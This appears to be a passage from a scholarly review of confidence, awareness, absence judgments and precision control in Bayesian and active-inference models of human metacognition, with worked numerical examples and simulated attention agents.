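As the correlation between the decision and confidence signals rises towards 1, with the noise in the confidence signal unchanged, the two signals go wrong together more often and the agent detects fewer of its errors. A partly independent view of the same scene is therefore more useful for finding mistakes than full access to the evidence behind a choice. The stochastic detection and retrieval model, a rival model of confidence in memory, predicts instead that a closer correlation should help people distinguish their correct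 answers from their errors. Experiments could in principle decide between the two models.

### Do people treat their choices as evidence?

As a stimulus becomes stronger, people become more confident in their correct choices and less confident in their errors. This well-known result does not help distinguish the three architectures, because all three produce it. The effect of choosing on confidence is more informative. If people use their choices as evidence, choosing before rating their confidence should make the ratings better at distinguishing correct from incorrect answers, and lower on average.

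Marta Siedlecka and colleagues had already run such an experiment, though Fleming and Daw learned of it only after making this prediction. Participants judged whether a word was the solution to an anagram they had studied. Confidence ratings tracked accuracy better among participants who made this judgment before rating their confidence than among those who rated first. Average confidence was also lower among those who judged first, though not significantly. But they may also have had longer to think, and if they used that time to gather more evidence, the postdecisional architecture could explain the improvement.

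Brain stimulation gives more specific support. In an earlier study, Fleming and colleagues applied magnetic pulses to the premotor cortex, which helps to prepare movements, while people made difficult visual judgments. People were less confident in their correct choices when the stimulation did not match the action they had chosen, and more confident when it did, but their accuracy did not change. Movement signals seem to have affected how people assessed their judgments, even though those signals contained no information about the stimulus.

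Some evidence also suggests that choices and confidence depend on different information. *Action information contributes to metacognitive decision-making* describes earlier work in which some features of a stimulus explained how well people performed and others explained how well they assessed their performance. But Brian Maniscalco and Hakwan Lau found that a model with a noisy copy of the decision evidence fitted confidence ratings better than models with two parallel streams. Fleming and Daw reply that their architecture can resemble either, depending on the noise and the correlation. This makes the architecture a useful general framework, but few results could refute it unless researchers measure those quantities independently.

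### Awareness as an inference about presence

Confidence concerns whether a judgment was right. People can also report whether they saw anything at all, and Fleming (2020), in *Awareness as inference in a higher-order state space*, proposes that they make this report by a second-order inference too. His model has three levels. The lowest is the sensory data, X. Above it are the possible perceptual contents, W, such as an apple or an orange. At the top is a simple awareness state, A, which represents only whether any content is present. "Present" can lead to any of the contents, while "absent" leads to a single state with no content. To decide whether it saw something, the agent calculates

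P(A | X) ∝ P(A) × Σ_W P(W | A) × P(X | W)

where Σ_W means adding up over all possible contents. The agent can therefore be sure that something was there without being sure what it was.

An agent can also report seeing nothing and still have useful information about what was there. In one of Fleming's simulations, an agent has two detectors, one for stripes that lean left and one for stripes that lean right. When stripes appear, the matching detector averages 1.5 and the other 0.5, while a blank screen averages 0.5 on both. Each reading has a standard deviation of 1. Stripes and a blank screen are equally likely beforehand, as are the two kinds of stripes. If the left detector reads 0 and the right detector reads 1, the probability that stripes were present is only 0.41, so the agent reports seeing nothing. But if someone tells it that there were stripes and asks which way they leaned, it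 gives "right" a probability of 0.73. This resembles blindsight, in which people with damage to the visual cortex can perform well on visual tasks while having little idea of how well they are doing.

The model also offers an explanation for a brain imaging result. People sometimes fail to see a briefly shown word when another image quickly follows it. When they do report seeing the word, activity in parietal and prefrontal cortex rises sharply, an effect called global ignition. Global workspace theories attribute this to the brain broadcasting the word's content widely. Fleming's explanation instead relies on how far the simulated agent's beliefs moved from their starting point, which he used as a rough stand-in for brain activity. Beliefs about content moved much further when the agent reported "present" than "absent", because many contents fall under "present" but only one state falls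 under "absent". The difference grew as he made the sensory data more precise to represent a longer delay before the second image.

At the top level, however, "present" and "absent" changed the agent's beliefs by about the same amount. Fleming therefore predicts that somewhere high in the brain's hierarchy, absence is represented as actively as presence. He cites an experiment by Katharina Merten and Andreas Nieder in which monkeys reported whether a faint shape had appeared. Separate groups of neurons in the prefrontal cortex became active for "present" and "absent" decisions, with similar strength and timing, before the monkeys knew which movement they would need to make. This result fits Fleming's model but predates it, so it is weaker support than a successful new prediction would be.

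It is less clear that the awareness state represents anything about the agent's mind. In the equation, A is another hidden cause of the data, and an agent could use the same equation to work out whether there were stripes on the screen. Fleming says "absent" would be a better label than "unaware", since people who report seeing nothing are still aware of seeing nothing.

His thought experiment about a dark room comes closer to self-knowledge. Suppose a person's early visual activity is identical whether her eyes are open or closed, and someone tells her that there may have been a faint flash. If she knows her eyes were closed, she can be sure she did not see it. She can't learn from the state of her eyes whether there was a flash, but she can learn how much to trust her visual signals. In the 2019 preprint of the paper, Fleming suggests adding this kind of knowledge to the model, so that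 the awareness state would represent both whether the agent could have seen something and whether it did. This version of A would have to represent the perceiver as well as the scene.

### Why absence is harder to judge

To conclude that a road is empty, a driver has to believe that she would have seen a car if there had been one. In *Inference About Absence as a Window Into the Mental Self-Model*, Mazor (2025) argues that judgments of absence generally depend on beliefs like this about one's own perception. His example is a shopper who smells no durian, a very strong-smelling fruit, and sniffs a mandarin to check that her nose is working. If she can smell the mandarin, she can be more confident that there are no durians nearby, even though she has learned nothing about the shop's stock of them.

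In experiments with faint stimuli, people are slower and less confident when they report absence than when they report presence, even when they are right. Mazor thinks this is because they cannot tell how well they would have seen the stimulus had it been there. In support of this, the difference shrinks or reverses when experimenters make people miss the stimulus by distracting them rather than by degrading it. People may know when their attention has lapsed, and therefore when not seeing something is weak evidence that it was absent, but they apparently don't know when noise has blocked a signal earlier in visual processing.

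A simpler explanation for the difference in confidence is that a stimulus may produce a very strong signal on some trials and a weak one on others, whereas a blank screen always produces a weak signal. People would then sometimes have overwhelming evidence of presence but never of absence, even if they treated both the same way. The asymmetry would come from the sensory signals, not from any special reasoning about oneself.

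Mazor, Moran and Fleming (2021), in *Stage 2 Registered Report*, tested the related idea that people assume absence until they have evidence against it. If they do, similar differences should appear for missing features and for things that match expectations. They planned six experiments with at least 106 participants each. In one, people briefly saw a Q or an O, said which it was and rated their confidence. An O is a Q without the small stroke, so reporting an O is like reporting an absence. Other experiments compared curved with straight lines and a reversed N with a normal one.

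People were indeed slower and less confident when a feature was missing. But contrary to the researchers' prediction, people's confidence distinguished their correct answers from their errors equally well whether a small feature like the stroke was present or absent. Mazor and colleagues conclude that their results count against an explanation based on default reasoning and fit one based on early vision. They were not directly testing Fleming's awareness model, but their results make it risky to cite differences in confidence as evidence for it.

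### When the second inference is wrong

A second inference can fail even if it follows Bayes' rule perfectly, because it depends on what the agent believes about its own noise. In the example with the moving car, the agent chose "left", had a confidence signal of +1 and correctly concluded that it had probably made a mistake. If it wrongly believes that the standard deviation of its confidence signal is 2 instead of 1, it will give the signal less weight and rely more on its choice. With the same choice and signal, its confidence in "left" will then be 0.80 rather than 0.34, and it will not notice the error.

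People make systematic mistakes of this kind, as Herce Castañón, Moran and colleagues (2019) found in *Human noise blindness drives suboptimal cognitive inference*. They briefly showed participants a ring of eight striped patches and asked whether the patches tilted clockwise or anticlockwise on average. They made each patch harder to see by lowering the contrast, and made the patches harder to average by varying the tilts. In the conditions they compared, each change reduced accuracy by about 12 per cent.

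When judging their own accuracy, participants took low contrast into account but not the difficulty of averaging varied tilts. In one experiment, 20 people estimated the probability that each of their choices was correct. They were clearly overconfident when the tilts varied, more so than when the contrast was low. They were somewhat less confident on trials with varied tilts than on the easiest trials, but only because they took longer to answer and treated their slowness as a sign of difficulty. Someone timing their answers could have made the same inference. In another experiment, people could skip a trial and receive "correct" feedback 75 per cent of the time. They attempted more trials with varied tilts than with low contrast, although they were equally accurate on both.

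Suppose that an agent's processing adds a variance of 1 to an initial sensory variance of 1, but the agent ignores the added noise. A signal of +1 will make it 0.88 confident that the car is moving right, when it should be only 0.73 confident. It will also give too little weight to other information. If a reliable source says that there is a 75 per cent chance that the car is moving left, the agent should conclude that the car is moving right only if the signal is above 1.10, but it will do so for any signal above 0.55. Herce Castañón and colleagues gave 40 people hints of this strength about the tilt. The participants relied on the hints more when contrast was low, as they should have, but less when the tilts varied.

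The researchers also tested other explanations. Participants made the same mistake on trials where they correctly identified the variation in tilts, so the mistake did not depend on failing to notice it. The mistake also persisted when the amount of variation stayed constant over a whole block of trials, even though participants received feedback after each choice. Accuracy was the same with four patches as with eight, whereas four should have been easier if participants had looked at only some of the patches. A model that did not account for the noise from averaging fitted the data much better than one that accounted for all of its noise.

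The participants' success with low contrast also shows less self-knowledge than it seems to, because anyone can see that a patch is faint and guess that it will be hard to judge. Participants can also see that tilts vary, but to lower their confidence appropriately, they would have to know that their own averaging is unreliable. Active inference researchers would say that this requires parametric depth, meaning a generative model with beliefs about its own parameters. The participants either had no such belief about averaging or did not use it.

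### Introspection or ordinary inference?

A second inference that tracks how well the first one went resembles introspection in that its target is internal and its assessments are often right. In some data, people's confidence ratings even distinguish their correct answers from their errors better than the quality of their choices should allow if the choices and ratings depended on the same evidence.

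Early psychological theories treated self-assessment as direct. Fernández Velasco and Loev (2024), in *Metacognitive Feelings*, describe models in which a monitor detects a mental state and produces the corresponding feeling, so that detecting an error makes a person feel that she has made one. Psychologists largely abandoned these models in the 1990s because the models could not easily explain why people seemed to make up many of their reports. Later theories held that people rely on cues, such as how easily they process something. These cues can mislead people. In one experiment, a seat vibration too weak to notice made people more likely to say they recognised an item, whether or not they had seen it before.

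People who use cues to assess the first inference may still be observing it, however. According to these theories, seeing a car is also an inference from unreliable cues, yet we still say that people see cars. So the second inference could also count as observation, depending on where its evidence comes from.

Fleming and Daw's architecture is neutral on this question. If the confidence signal is a copy of the decision signal, the first inference causes part of the evidence for the second, and it is at least reasonable to call this introspection. If the two signals travel along parallel pathways, the agent is looking at the car twice and checking whether its choice agrees with the second look. It can become very good at detecting its errors this way while receiving nothing from the first inference except the choice, which a bystander could also see. A bystander with equally good eyesight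 might even do better, because her errors would be less correlated with the agent's. Accurate confidence therefore does not by itself show the privileged access that Song, Lederman and colleagues require.

For this reason, "ordinary inference with an internal target" seems the safer description of most confidence judgments. It also fits Carruthers's view that self-knowledge is interpretive. But an experiment could show that it is wrong in particular cases. Researchers would present an identical stimulus many times and analyze only the trials on which a person made the same choice. The strength of her decision signal would still vary because of noise in her brain. If her confidence rose and fell with that signal, separate processing of the stimulus could not explain the connection. If it did not, her confidence would probably come from a parallel pathway.

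Existing evidence is suggestive but does not settle whether a second inference can assess the first. Fleming and Daw cite work in which electrically stimulating neurons that represent sensory evidence changed both choices and confidence. An internal change can therefore affect confidence even when the stimulus stays the same. But the stimulated neurons may feed both the decision and confidence pathways, so the confidence signal could change without carrying any information about the decision signal itself.

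## Does control over precision make inference observable?

The people who judged tilted patches failed to allow for the noise in their own averaging. According to active inference, however, brains hold beliefs about the reliability, or precision, of many of their signals, and use those beliefs to weight each signal. Limanowski and Friston argue that such beliefs explain how a person can experience a percept as something her mind has constructed. If so, an agent that can adjust its precisions may have some access to its perceptual inference.

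### From precision to opacity

Their argument starts from the weighting of prediction errors. In *Cerebral hierarchies*, Kanai, Komura and colleagues (2015) compare this weighting to adjusting the volume of different channels.

The brain can estimate a signal's precision from prediction errors, without being given it directly. Suppose an agent looks at a parked car four times, and its readings miss the predicted distance by 2, −1, −2 and 1 metres. These errors average zero, so the agent has no reason to change its estimate of the distance. Their squares average 2.5, which suggests a variance of about 2.5 and a precision of about 0.4. In the model that Kanai and colleagues describe, prediction errors likewise drive expectations about content, and squared prediction errors drive expectations about precision. The model subtracts predictions of content from the signals below, then uses predictions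 of precision to strengthen or weaken the remaining errors.

Limanowski and Friston equate this process with attention and compare predictions of precision with the predictions that produce movement in active inference. On this theory, someone raises her arm because her brain predicts how a raised arm would feel and her reflexes make the prediction come true. Similarly, when higher levels predict that a signal will be precise, the signal gets more weight. Limanowski and Friston use the term "mental action" for any sending of predicted precision to lower levels, whether or not the person intends it, although the term normally suggests something deliberate, like deciding to follow the bass line of a song.

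For Metzinger, a representation is opaque if introspective attention can reach its construction. Limanowski and Friston assume that introspective attention uses the same mechanism as ordinary attention, applied to conscious representations. On this assumption, if higher levels can predict the precision of the errors that feed into a percept, introspective attention can reach the percept's construction, and the percept can become opaque. Playing on the Latin *opacus* ("darkened"), they add that a person can "see the dark" when she has beliefs about her own very low precision.

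This last step is the weakest. Weighting errors is part of constructing a percept, so an agent that changes the weights acts on the construction. But it can do so without observing the construction, just as someone can turn up a radio without learning how the station made the programme.

### Which precision matters

Limanowski and Friston do not count every change in weighting as mental action. When someone walks from a sunny street into a dark cinema, her visual system adapts, and its neurons adjust their responses to the contrast of what she sees. The account excludes such adjustments because they can happen locally, without a prediction from a higher level.

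The exclusion also makes sense for introspection. If one small circuit sets and uses a weight, the rest of the brain may have no record of it, and in that case the person could not report it. To predict the weight, a higher level must represent it in some form. *Bayesian theories of consciousness*, a review, concludes that brains need a higher-order model of some kind to manage precisions efficiently. However, such a model contains the precision the brain expects, which may differ from the weight a signal actually receives, for instance if a local circuit has since adapted.

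For Limanowski and Friston, the precision that matters for opacity is that of the prediction errors that inform an estimate, such as the 0.5 that the agent gave its measurement in the example of the car at dusk. The posterior precision of 0.75 instead describes how sure the agent is of the distance. Someone can be certain that she sees a spiral and equally certain that it is a hallucination, or be very unsure how far away a car is while the car seems entirely real.

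Limanowski and Friston think that transparency is the default because opacity takes computational effort and attention. They also take this to suggest that the capacity for opacity developed late, both in evolution and in childhood. But many opaque states seem to take no effort. Afterimages and synaesthetic colours can look unreal immediately, and people with derealisation are not trying to make their surroundings seem unreal. Limanowski and Friston treat derealisation as a rare exception in which inference about precision has gone wrong. Like Seth, they explain afterimages by how the image behaves when the eyes move, which a person can notice without having controlled any precision.

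### What the agent at dusk would learn

Even if control over precision does make a percept opaque, it is a further question how much of the inference the agent can then observe. With only its posterior, which had a mean of 14 metres and a precision of 0.75, the agent at dusk could not tell whether it had relied mostly on its eyes or on its expectations. Suppose it now also knows that its sensory precision was 0.5. Precisions add, so it can calculate the precision of its prior:

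prior precision = 0.75 − 0.5 = 0.25

The agent can also calculate that its eyes had a weight of 0.5 / 0.75, or two thirds. It can therefore rule out the other inference that led to the same posterior, in which its eyes had a weight of only one third. Engineers call this kind of weight the Kalman gain when a tracking filter applies it to a new measurement, and *Uncertainty, epistemics and active inference* compares precision weighting in the brain to the Kalman gain.

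This is genuine progress, but the agent still doesn't know its prior mean p or its measurement o. It knows only that

0.25p + 0.5o = 10.5

and infinitely many pairs of values satisfy this equation:

| Prior mean (metres) | Measurement (metres) | Effect of the prior on the estimate |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 17 | Made the car seem 3 metres closer |
| 10 | 16 | Made the car seem 2 metres closer |
| 14 | 14 | None |
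| 20 | 11 | Made the car seem 3 metres further away |

The agent knows exactly how much weight its expectations had, which is a parameter of the inference, but it doesn't know what it expected or even whether its expectations changed what it saw.

The agent would do much better if it could also read its prediction errors. In predictive coding, neurons signal errors already weighted by their precision. *The functional anatomy of attention* (Brown and Friston, 2013) attributes this signalling to superficial pyramidal cells, neurons in the upper layers of the cortex. Once the agent has settled on 14 metres, its measurement of 16 is 2 metres above the estimate, which gives a weighted error of 0.5 × 2 = 1. Its prior mean of 10 is 4 metres below it, which gives 0.25 × 4 = 1 in the opposite direction. The estimate stops changing because the two errors balance. In the other inference, the weighted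 errors are 0.25 × 4 and 0.5 × 2, so both are again 1.

An agent that could sense only these weighted errors therefore could not tell the two inferences apart. But if it also knew that its sensory precision was 0.5, it could divide the weighted error of 1 by 0.5, conclude that its measurement was 2 metres beyond its estimate, and then work out its prior mean as well. It would then know all the inputs to the inference, but not whether it had reached 14 metres in one step or by gradual correction.

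Limanowski and Friston say that introspective attention is directed at prediction errors, but on their account, attending to an error means giving it more weight, which is different from finding out how large it is. Higher levels of the brain receive weighted errors and use them to revise their estimates, but this does not mean that a person could notice or report those errors.

The agent also needs to learn its sensory precision. To do this, it would have to look at the same car repeatedly, since the differences between those readings come only from sensory noise. Recording its prediction errors across many different cars would not be enough, because those errors vary equally in the two inferences. If the agent believed its sensory precision was 0.25 when it was really 0.5, it would mistake the first inference for the second.

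### Changing a precision on purpose

An agent with control over its precisions could also experiment on itself. Suppose it raises its sensory precision from 0.5 to 1 while its prior and its measurement stay the same:

posterior precision = 0.25 + 1 = 1.25

posterior mean = (0.25 × 10 + 1 × 16) / 1.25 = 14.8

The car now seems 0.8 metres further away. If the agent multiplies each estimate by that estimate's precision, it gets 10.5 before the change and 18.5 after. Dividing the difference of 8 by the added precision of 0.5 gives 16 metres, the agent's original measurement. The agent can then work out that its prior mean was 10 metres.

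The agent on a psychedelic drug could do a similar calculation, but it had to know which parameter the drug had changed. An agent that made the change itself may already know this. If it saw the car recede as it gave its eyes more weight, it could infer, even without any numbers, that its eyes had placed the car further away than its expectations had. This is probably the best argument that control over precision gives access to inference.

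An agent could calculate its prior by changing the precision of a sample and comparing the percepts before and after, but human attention may rarely allow this experiment. *A World Unto Itself* distinguishes two meanings of "attention" in active inference: choosing what to sample and weighting the samples by their precision. The experiment requires changing the weights without taking another sample, but someone who attends more closely to a car usually looks at it again and gets a new measurement. She also has no obvious way to tell whether she has doubled a precision or raised it by a tenth. An observer who knew both percepts and the change in precision could also calculate the prior, so the agent has privileged access only if it knows about the change in a way that the observer cannot.

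### Precision without opacity

The most serious objection is that people adjust precision all the time while things still seem real to them. Brown and Friston studied an ordinary case with 14 people. Each stared at a cross on a screen until an arrow pointing to the lower left or right corner replaced it. A white circle then usually appeared in that corner, but sometimes in the other, and participants pressed a button as soon as they saw it. They responded about 20 milliseconds faster when the arrow had pointed to the correct side.

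The researchers recorded the magnetic fields produced by brain activity and compared models of how the arrow might have changed that activity. They concluded that the responses almost certainly reflected differences in the gain of superficial pyramidal cells and in how higher areas adjusted that gain. The evidence is indirect, because they averaged the recordings of all 14 people and relied on a model in which gain stands for precision. But if their interpretation is right, the adjustment of gain by higher areas was top-down control of precision. Nobody asked the participants whether the circle seemed like a representation, but an arrow is unlikely to have made it seem like one.

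In a simulation, Kanai and colleagues gave a predictive coding model a noisy image containing an object with the same average brightness as its background but more variation from point to point. The model found the object by predicting precision from a higher level, which made it respond more to input from the object than from the background. By Limanowski and Friston's definition this was mental action, but the model used it to locate something in the world. The model was not conscious, so nothing could seem real or unreal to it. The simulation still shows that a system can predict the precision of its signals for purely perceptual purposes, without learning that its percepts are constructions.

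Limanowski and Friston could reply that they claim only that attention gives percepts the capacity to become opaque. This avoids the objection, because a percept with that capacity may never become opaque. But people can attend to almost anything they consciously see, so almost all their percepts must have the capacity, and something else has to explain why so few seem unreal. Limanowski and Friston also suggest that the same mechanism underlies unconscious inference, where the distinction between transparent and opaque doesn't apply.

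A more recent version of active inference makes the problem worse. In *The role of active inference in conscious awareness*, Robinson, Corcoran and colleagues, including Friston (2025), defend the hypothesis that active inference is necessary for any change in what a person consciously perceives. They describe attention as control of precision guided by a policy, a sequence of actions the agent may carry out, including mental ones. If every change in conscious content requires this control, it also occurs whenever a person notices an ordinary car, so it cannot distinguish a percept that seems constructed from one that seems real.

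They also say that some mental activity, including imagery, need not be guided by a policy in this formal sense. But imagery seems to be a clear case of opacity, since people usually know that they are imagining something. If they can know this without policy-guided control of precision, such control is not necessary for opacity either.

Robinson and colleagues' planned experiment will not settle this question. Participants will watch a pattern of crosses rotate around a central dot until a photograph of a face, some way from the dot, disappears from their awareness. They will then either move their eyes to where the face was or keep them still while the display moves to produce the same changes on the retina. Robinson and colleagues predict that the face will reappear sooner when people move their eyes, but they published this plan while still collecting data, so it contains no results.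 The results could show whether acting helps people become aware of a face, but the experiment does not measure whether the face seems constructed.

### Hallucinations and fog

Hallucinations pose a related problem. If attending to a percept exposes its construction, someone who attends closely to a hallucination should begin to experience it as a product of her mind. Limanowski and Friston acknowledge that this need not happen, but argue that their account is consistent with such cases because opacity depends on how higher levels deploy precision, not on how precise the hallucinated content is.

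That explains why a vivid hallucination is not automatically more or less real than a faint one. But on their account attention is itself the deployment of precision, so this does not explain why attending to a hallucination often fails to make it seem unreal. They might reply that the person has to attend to the processing that informs the hallucination rather than to its content. The distinction is sensible, but they would then have to explain how the two kinds of attention differ, when both consist of giving more weight to prediction errors.

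They do mention that abnormally increased attention may sometimes lead to a loss of transparency. Their example is someone whose movements suffer because she pays too much attention to carrying them out. But she could become aware of the details of her movements without experiencing her body as a representation.

A prediction of very low precision cannot be enough to make a percept opaque either, though their remark about seeing the dark suggests that it might be. A driver in fog knows that she can see very little and should give her eyes less weight. The road may look blurred or empty, but she thinks that the fog is outside the car and doesn't usually feel that her mind is making up the road. To explain opacity, the account would need to add that the brain attributes the low precision to itself rather than to the world. Opacity would then depend on what the brain takes to be the source of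 the uncertainty, which control over precision does not determine.

### When precision changes unexpectedly

Derealisation and drug effects look like more promising cases for Limanowski and Friston's account, because the opacity would not depend on a deliberate act. They propose that an illness or a drug can change the precision of perceptual prediction errors. Higher levels then revise their beliefs about precision in a way that conflicts with their usual expectations, which may destroy transparency. Ordinary attention also changes precision, but presumably in ways the brain expects, so they need to explain only why an unexpected change makes things seem unreal.

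Lyon and Farennikova (2022), in *Through the Psychedelic Looking-Glass*, question whether psychedelics always increase opacity. They were replying to the philosopher Chris Letheby, who attributes the benefits of psychedelic therapy partly to increased opacity. They agree that psychedelics can make people see their thoughts and beliefs as mere representations, but argue that the drugs disrupt attention in a way that can just as easily increase transparency. They quote a report of a person who listened to music after taking psilocybin and felt that they were the music. They also quote an ayahuasca researcher who says that many people who drink it describe what they see as more real than reality.

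These reports do not show that the processing behind the percepts had become harder to access. Lyon and Farennikova use "transparency" more broadly than Metzinger does, counting absorption in an experience and a feeling of unity with it as signs of transparency. They also rely on selected interviews and do not measure attention or precision. But if psychedelics do disturb precision, the reports are evidence against a simple rule that disturbed precision makes things seem unreal. Limanowski and Friston could say that the effect depends on which precision changes and in which direction, but the reports cannot test their account until they specify both.

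Even a disturbance that makes perception seem unreal need not reveal which precision has changed. *I overthink—Therefore I am not*, a paper on depersonalisation, compares the loss of transparency to a crack in a window. The crack makes the viewer notice the glass, but she could notice the glass without knowing how much it distorts the view.

### How to test the connection

Limanowski and Friston call their proposal an "initial attempt" and offer no simulation or experiment to support it. They suggest using virtual reality to change people's beliefs about whether an experience is constructed, while recording their brain activity. This could show which brain areas are involved, but if the virtual scene also changed, it would be unclear whether control of precision had made the difference.

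It would be better to keep the display and its noise the same and change only how reliable people expect the display to be. Before each trial, a cue could tell participants whether to expect a clear or a noisy view of an object. Researchers could estimate the resulting change in gain from brain recordings, as Brown and Friston did, and ask participants how real the object seemed. If the cue reliably changed the gain but never how real the object seemed, top-down control of precision would not be enough for opacity.

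To test introspection, experimenters would also have to ask participants how much they had relied on what they saw rather than on what they expected. The cue would give away part of the answer, so the useful comparison, as with confidence, would be between trials with the same cue and display but different gain. If participants' answers tracked the gain across these trials, participants would have access to a parameter of their own inference that a bystander could not work out from the cue or the display.

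## What does an agent that models its own attention know?

Some researchers have built simulated agents that estimate what their own attention is doing and act on the estimate. They are useful for studying introspection because anyone can check which parts of their own inference the agents represent, which nobody can yet do with a brain.

All of them need parametric depth, which *Deep computational neurophenomenology* describes as a model's ability to form beliefs about its own parameters. A model can have many levels without it. For example, a model might explain a brake light by a car ahead, the car by a traffic jam and the jam by the time of day, but these are all facts about the world. It gains parametric depth when it also represents something like "my eyes are unreliable tonight", a belief about how much weight to give its own measurements.

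### Confidence in a plan

An early model of this kind, by Casper Hesp and colleagues, concerned action rather than perception. In active inference, an agent gives each policy a score, its expected free energy (G), and prefers policies with low scores. Whyte, Corcoran and colleagues (2024), in *On the Minimal Theory of Consciousness Implicit in Active Inference*, explain that a policy scores badly if it is likely to lead to unwanted or ambiguous observations, and well if it is likely to teach the agent something about its own model. The agent then gives each policy a probability:

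P(policy) ∝ exp(−γ × G)

Here γ is the precision of the agent's action model, or how much it trusts its own scores. Suppose turning left has a score of 1 and turning right has a score of 2. If γ is 2, the agent gives turning left a probability of 0.88. If γ is 0.5, the probability is 0.62. The agent prefers left either way, but it is less confident when γ is 0.5.

Hesp and colleagues let their agent infer γ from experience. The agent's confidence rises when new observations support the plans it already favoured, and falls when they support other plans. A slower level of the model summarises these changes as a state that Hesp and colleagues interpret as feeling good or bad. This state helps set the agent's confidence the next time it plans.

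The agent therefore has a belief about how well its planning works, but not about why. Its confidence could be high because its model of the world is accurate or because its recent tasks have been easy.

### Perception, attention and awareness of attention

Sandved-Smith, Hesp and colleagues (2021), in *Towards a computational phenomenology of mental action*, extended this approach to attention. Their agent performs an oddball task, in which it hears a series of mostly identical tones and has to detect the occasional different one, the deviant. Its model has three levels. Oyama, Matsumoto and Tani (2025), in *Modeling autonomous shifts between focus state and mind-wandering*, match each level with a question:

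| Level | Possible states | Question |
|---|---|---|
| Perception | Standard tone or deviant tone | What am I perceiving? |
| Attention | Focused or distracted | What am I paying attention to? |
| Meta-awareness | High or low | How aware am I of where my attention is? |

The attentional state sets the precision of the evidence about the tones. The meta-awareness state sets the precision of the evidence about attention.

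Suppose, for example, that a deviant tone produces a deviant-sounding signal with probability 0.75, and a standard tone produces the same signal with probability 0.25. The model applies a precision by raising both numbers to that power and dividing each by their sum. If the agent is focused and the precision is 2, the numbers become 0.5625 and 0.0625, which normalise to 0.90 and 0.10. If it is distracted and the precision is 0.5, they become 0.87 and 0.50, which normalise to about 0.63 and 0.37. A precision of 1 would leave the numbers unchanged, and a precision of 0 would make them equal, so the signal would have no effect.

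Suppose also that the agent expects one tone in five to be deviant. Bayes' rule then gives these results:

| | Focused | Distracted |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of a deviant before the signal | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| After a deviant-sounding signal | 0.69 | 0.30 |
| After a standard-sounding signal | 0.03 | 0.13 |

The agent receives the same deviant-sounding signal in both states, but concludes that the tone was deviant only if it is focused.

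### Catching a lapse

The simulated agent goes through a cycle that meditators often describe. It focuses on the tones until its attention drifts, and it does not notice for a while. Then it infers that it is distracted and returns its attention to the tones. Sandved-Smith and colleagues treat this return as a mental action, which the agent selects the same way it would a bodily movement. *From self-organizing systems to subjective temporal extension* (2024), which reuses their architecture, describes two such actions: "stay" keeps the current attentional state and "switch" flips it.

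The agent detects its own lapses of attention with the same arithmetic it uses to detect deviant tones. Suppose it thinks there is a 0.20 chance that its attention has drifted, then gets a sign of distraction that is three times as likely if it is distracted as if it is focused. If meta-awareness is high and this evidence has a precision of 2, the probability that the agent is distracted rises to 0.69, and it has good reason to switch. If meta-awareness is low and the precision is 0.5, the probability rises only to 0.30. The agent would then need three independent signs like this in total before it thought it was more likely distracted than focused, and until then it would keep missing deviant tones.

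The simulations behaved similarly. Oyama and colleagues report that when Sandved-Smith and colleagues changed the agent's meta-awareness from high to low, it became distracted more often and tended to take longer to refocus.

### What the attentional level leaves out

This agent knows something about its own inference that most perceivers apparently do not. "Focused" means high sensory precision, so a belief about being focused is a belief about a parameter of that inference. Such beliefs are the third of the four grades of access.

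But the agent's knowledge is narrow. It represents the precision only as one of two values. It uses the 0.75 that connects tones with signals and the 0.20 probability it had given to a deviant, but it has no beliefs about either number. It also has no access to the fourth grade, the steps. It applies Bayes' rule at every level without representing the rule, so it could not report whether it had reached 0.69 in one calculation or by gradual correction.

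Even the agent's belief about precision may rest on weak evidence. In *Designing explainable artificial intelligence with active inference*, Mahault Albarracin and colleagues describe the attentional level as taking the posteriors of the perceptual level as its data. But agents with different precisions can reach the same posterior if their priors differ. After a deviant-sounding signal, the focused agent that expected a deviant with a probability of 0.20 and a distracted agent that expected one with a probability of 0.57 both end up at 0.69. An attentional level that received only this number would be in the same position as the agent at dusk, and could not determine whether the agent was focused.

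The agent could do better over many tones. As the signals change, its probability of a deviant swings between 0.03 and 0.69 while it is focused, but only between 0.13 and 0.30 while it is distracted. Wide swings therefore indicate focus, as long as the agent's expectations about the tones stay the same. Like the agent with the tape measure, it would be making an inference from a pattern in its own percepts, although a bystander could not see these percepts as easily as written estimates of distance.

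Another difficulty is that the agent's beliefs about its attention also affect its attention. Albarracin and colleagues write that the top level of the architecture "recognizes and instantiates" an attentional set. If the agent's belief that it is focused raised its sensory precision, the belief would make itself true rather than detect an existing state, so many philosophers would not call it introspection. The belief can count as detection only if the agent's attention can drift while it still believes it is focused, and if perceptual evidence can then correct the belief. The oddball agent seems to meet this requirement, because it can stay distracted for some time before inferring that it is.

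### A network that drifts by itself

Oyama and colleagues wanted a model that would drift and refocus without anyone changing its settings. They used a recurrent neural network, which processes a sequence one step at a time and carries information forward from each step to the next. It minimises a version of free energy with an additional weight, w, called the meta-prior:

free energy = w × complexity − accuracy

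Accuracy measures how well the network's estimate fits its input, and complexity measures how far the estimate has moved from the network's expectations. A high w therefore keeps the estimate close to those expectations. In the example of the car at dusk, with an expected distance of 10 metres and a measurement of 16, a w of 1 gives the usual estimate of 14 metres. Raising w to 10 lowers the estimate to 11 metres, and reducing w to 0.1 raises it to 15.7.

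The network learned four repeating patterns that followed one another at random. Oyama and colleagues then showed it only one of the patterns. When w was 0.01, the network reproduced the pattern accurately, which they compare to being focused. When w was 100, it drifted into the other patterns it had learned, whatever its input, which they compare to mind-wandering.

A rule changes w according to the network's average recent error. When the network is focused, it becomes more likely to start wandering as its error falls. The chance of a switch is 12 per cent at an error of 0.17, 50 per cent at 0.15 and 88 per cent at 0.13. When the network is wandering, it becomes more likely to refocus as its error rises towards 0.40. With these settings, the network began to wander an average of 1.78 times per 1,000 steps.

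This fits the finding that people's minds often wander during easy tasks, although Oyama and colleagues compared the network with human behaviour only in general terms. The network also shows that an agent can regularly recover from distraction without believing that it was distracted. The rule acts on the error and the network refocuses, but the network represents neither w nor whether it is wandering. The preprint *Modeling Autonomous Shifts Between Focus State and Mind-Wandering* (2024) acknowledges that the model had no mechanism for inferring such a state and so could not account for people becoming aware that their minds have wandered.

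The published article speculates that awareness arises when the network refocuses at an error above a "consciousness threshold". Suppose this threshold were 0.41. A network that refocused at an error of 0.42 would be aware of having wandered, while one that refocused at 0.40 would not, even though both followed the same rule and represented the same things. The threshold might still predict when people report noticing a lapse, but it would not explain what they noticed.

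Oyama and colleagues also suggest a more promising extension, which they have not yet built. A further network would predict the average error, and awareness would occur when this prediction was wrong by enough. This agent would have expectations about its own performance, which the current network lacks.

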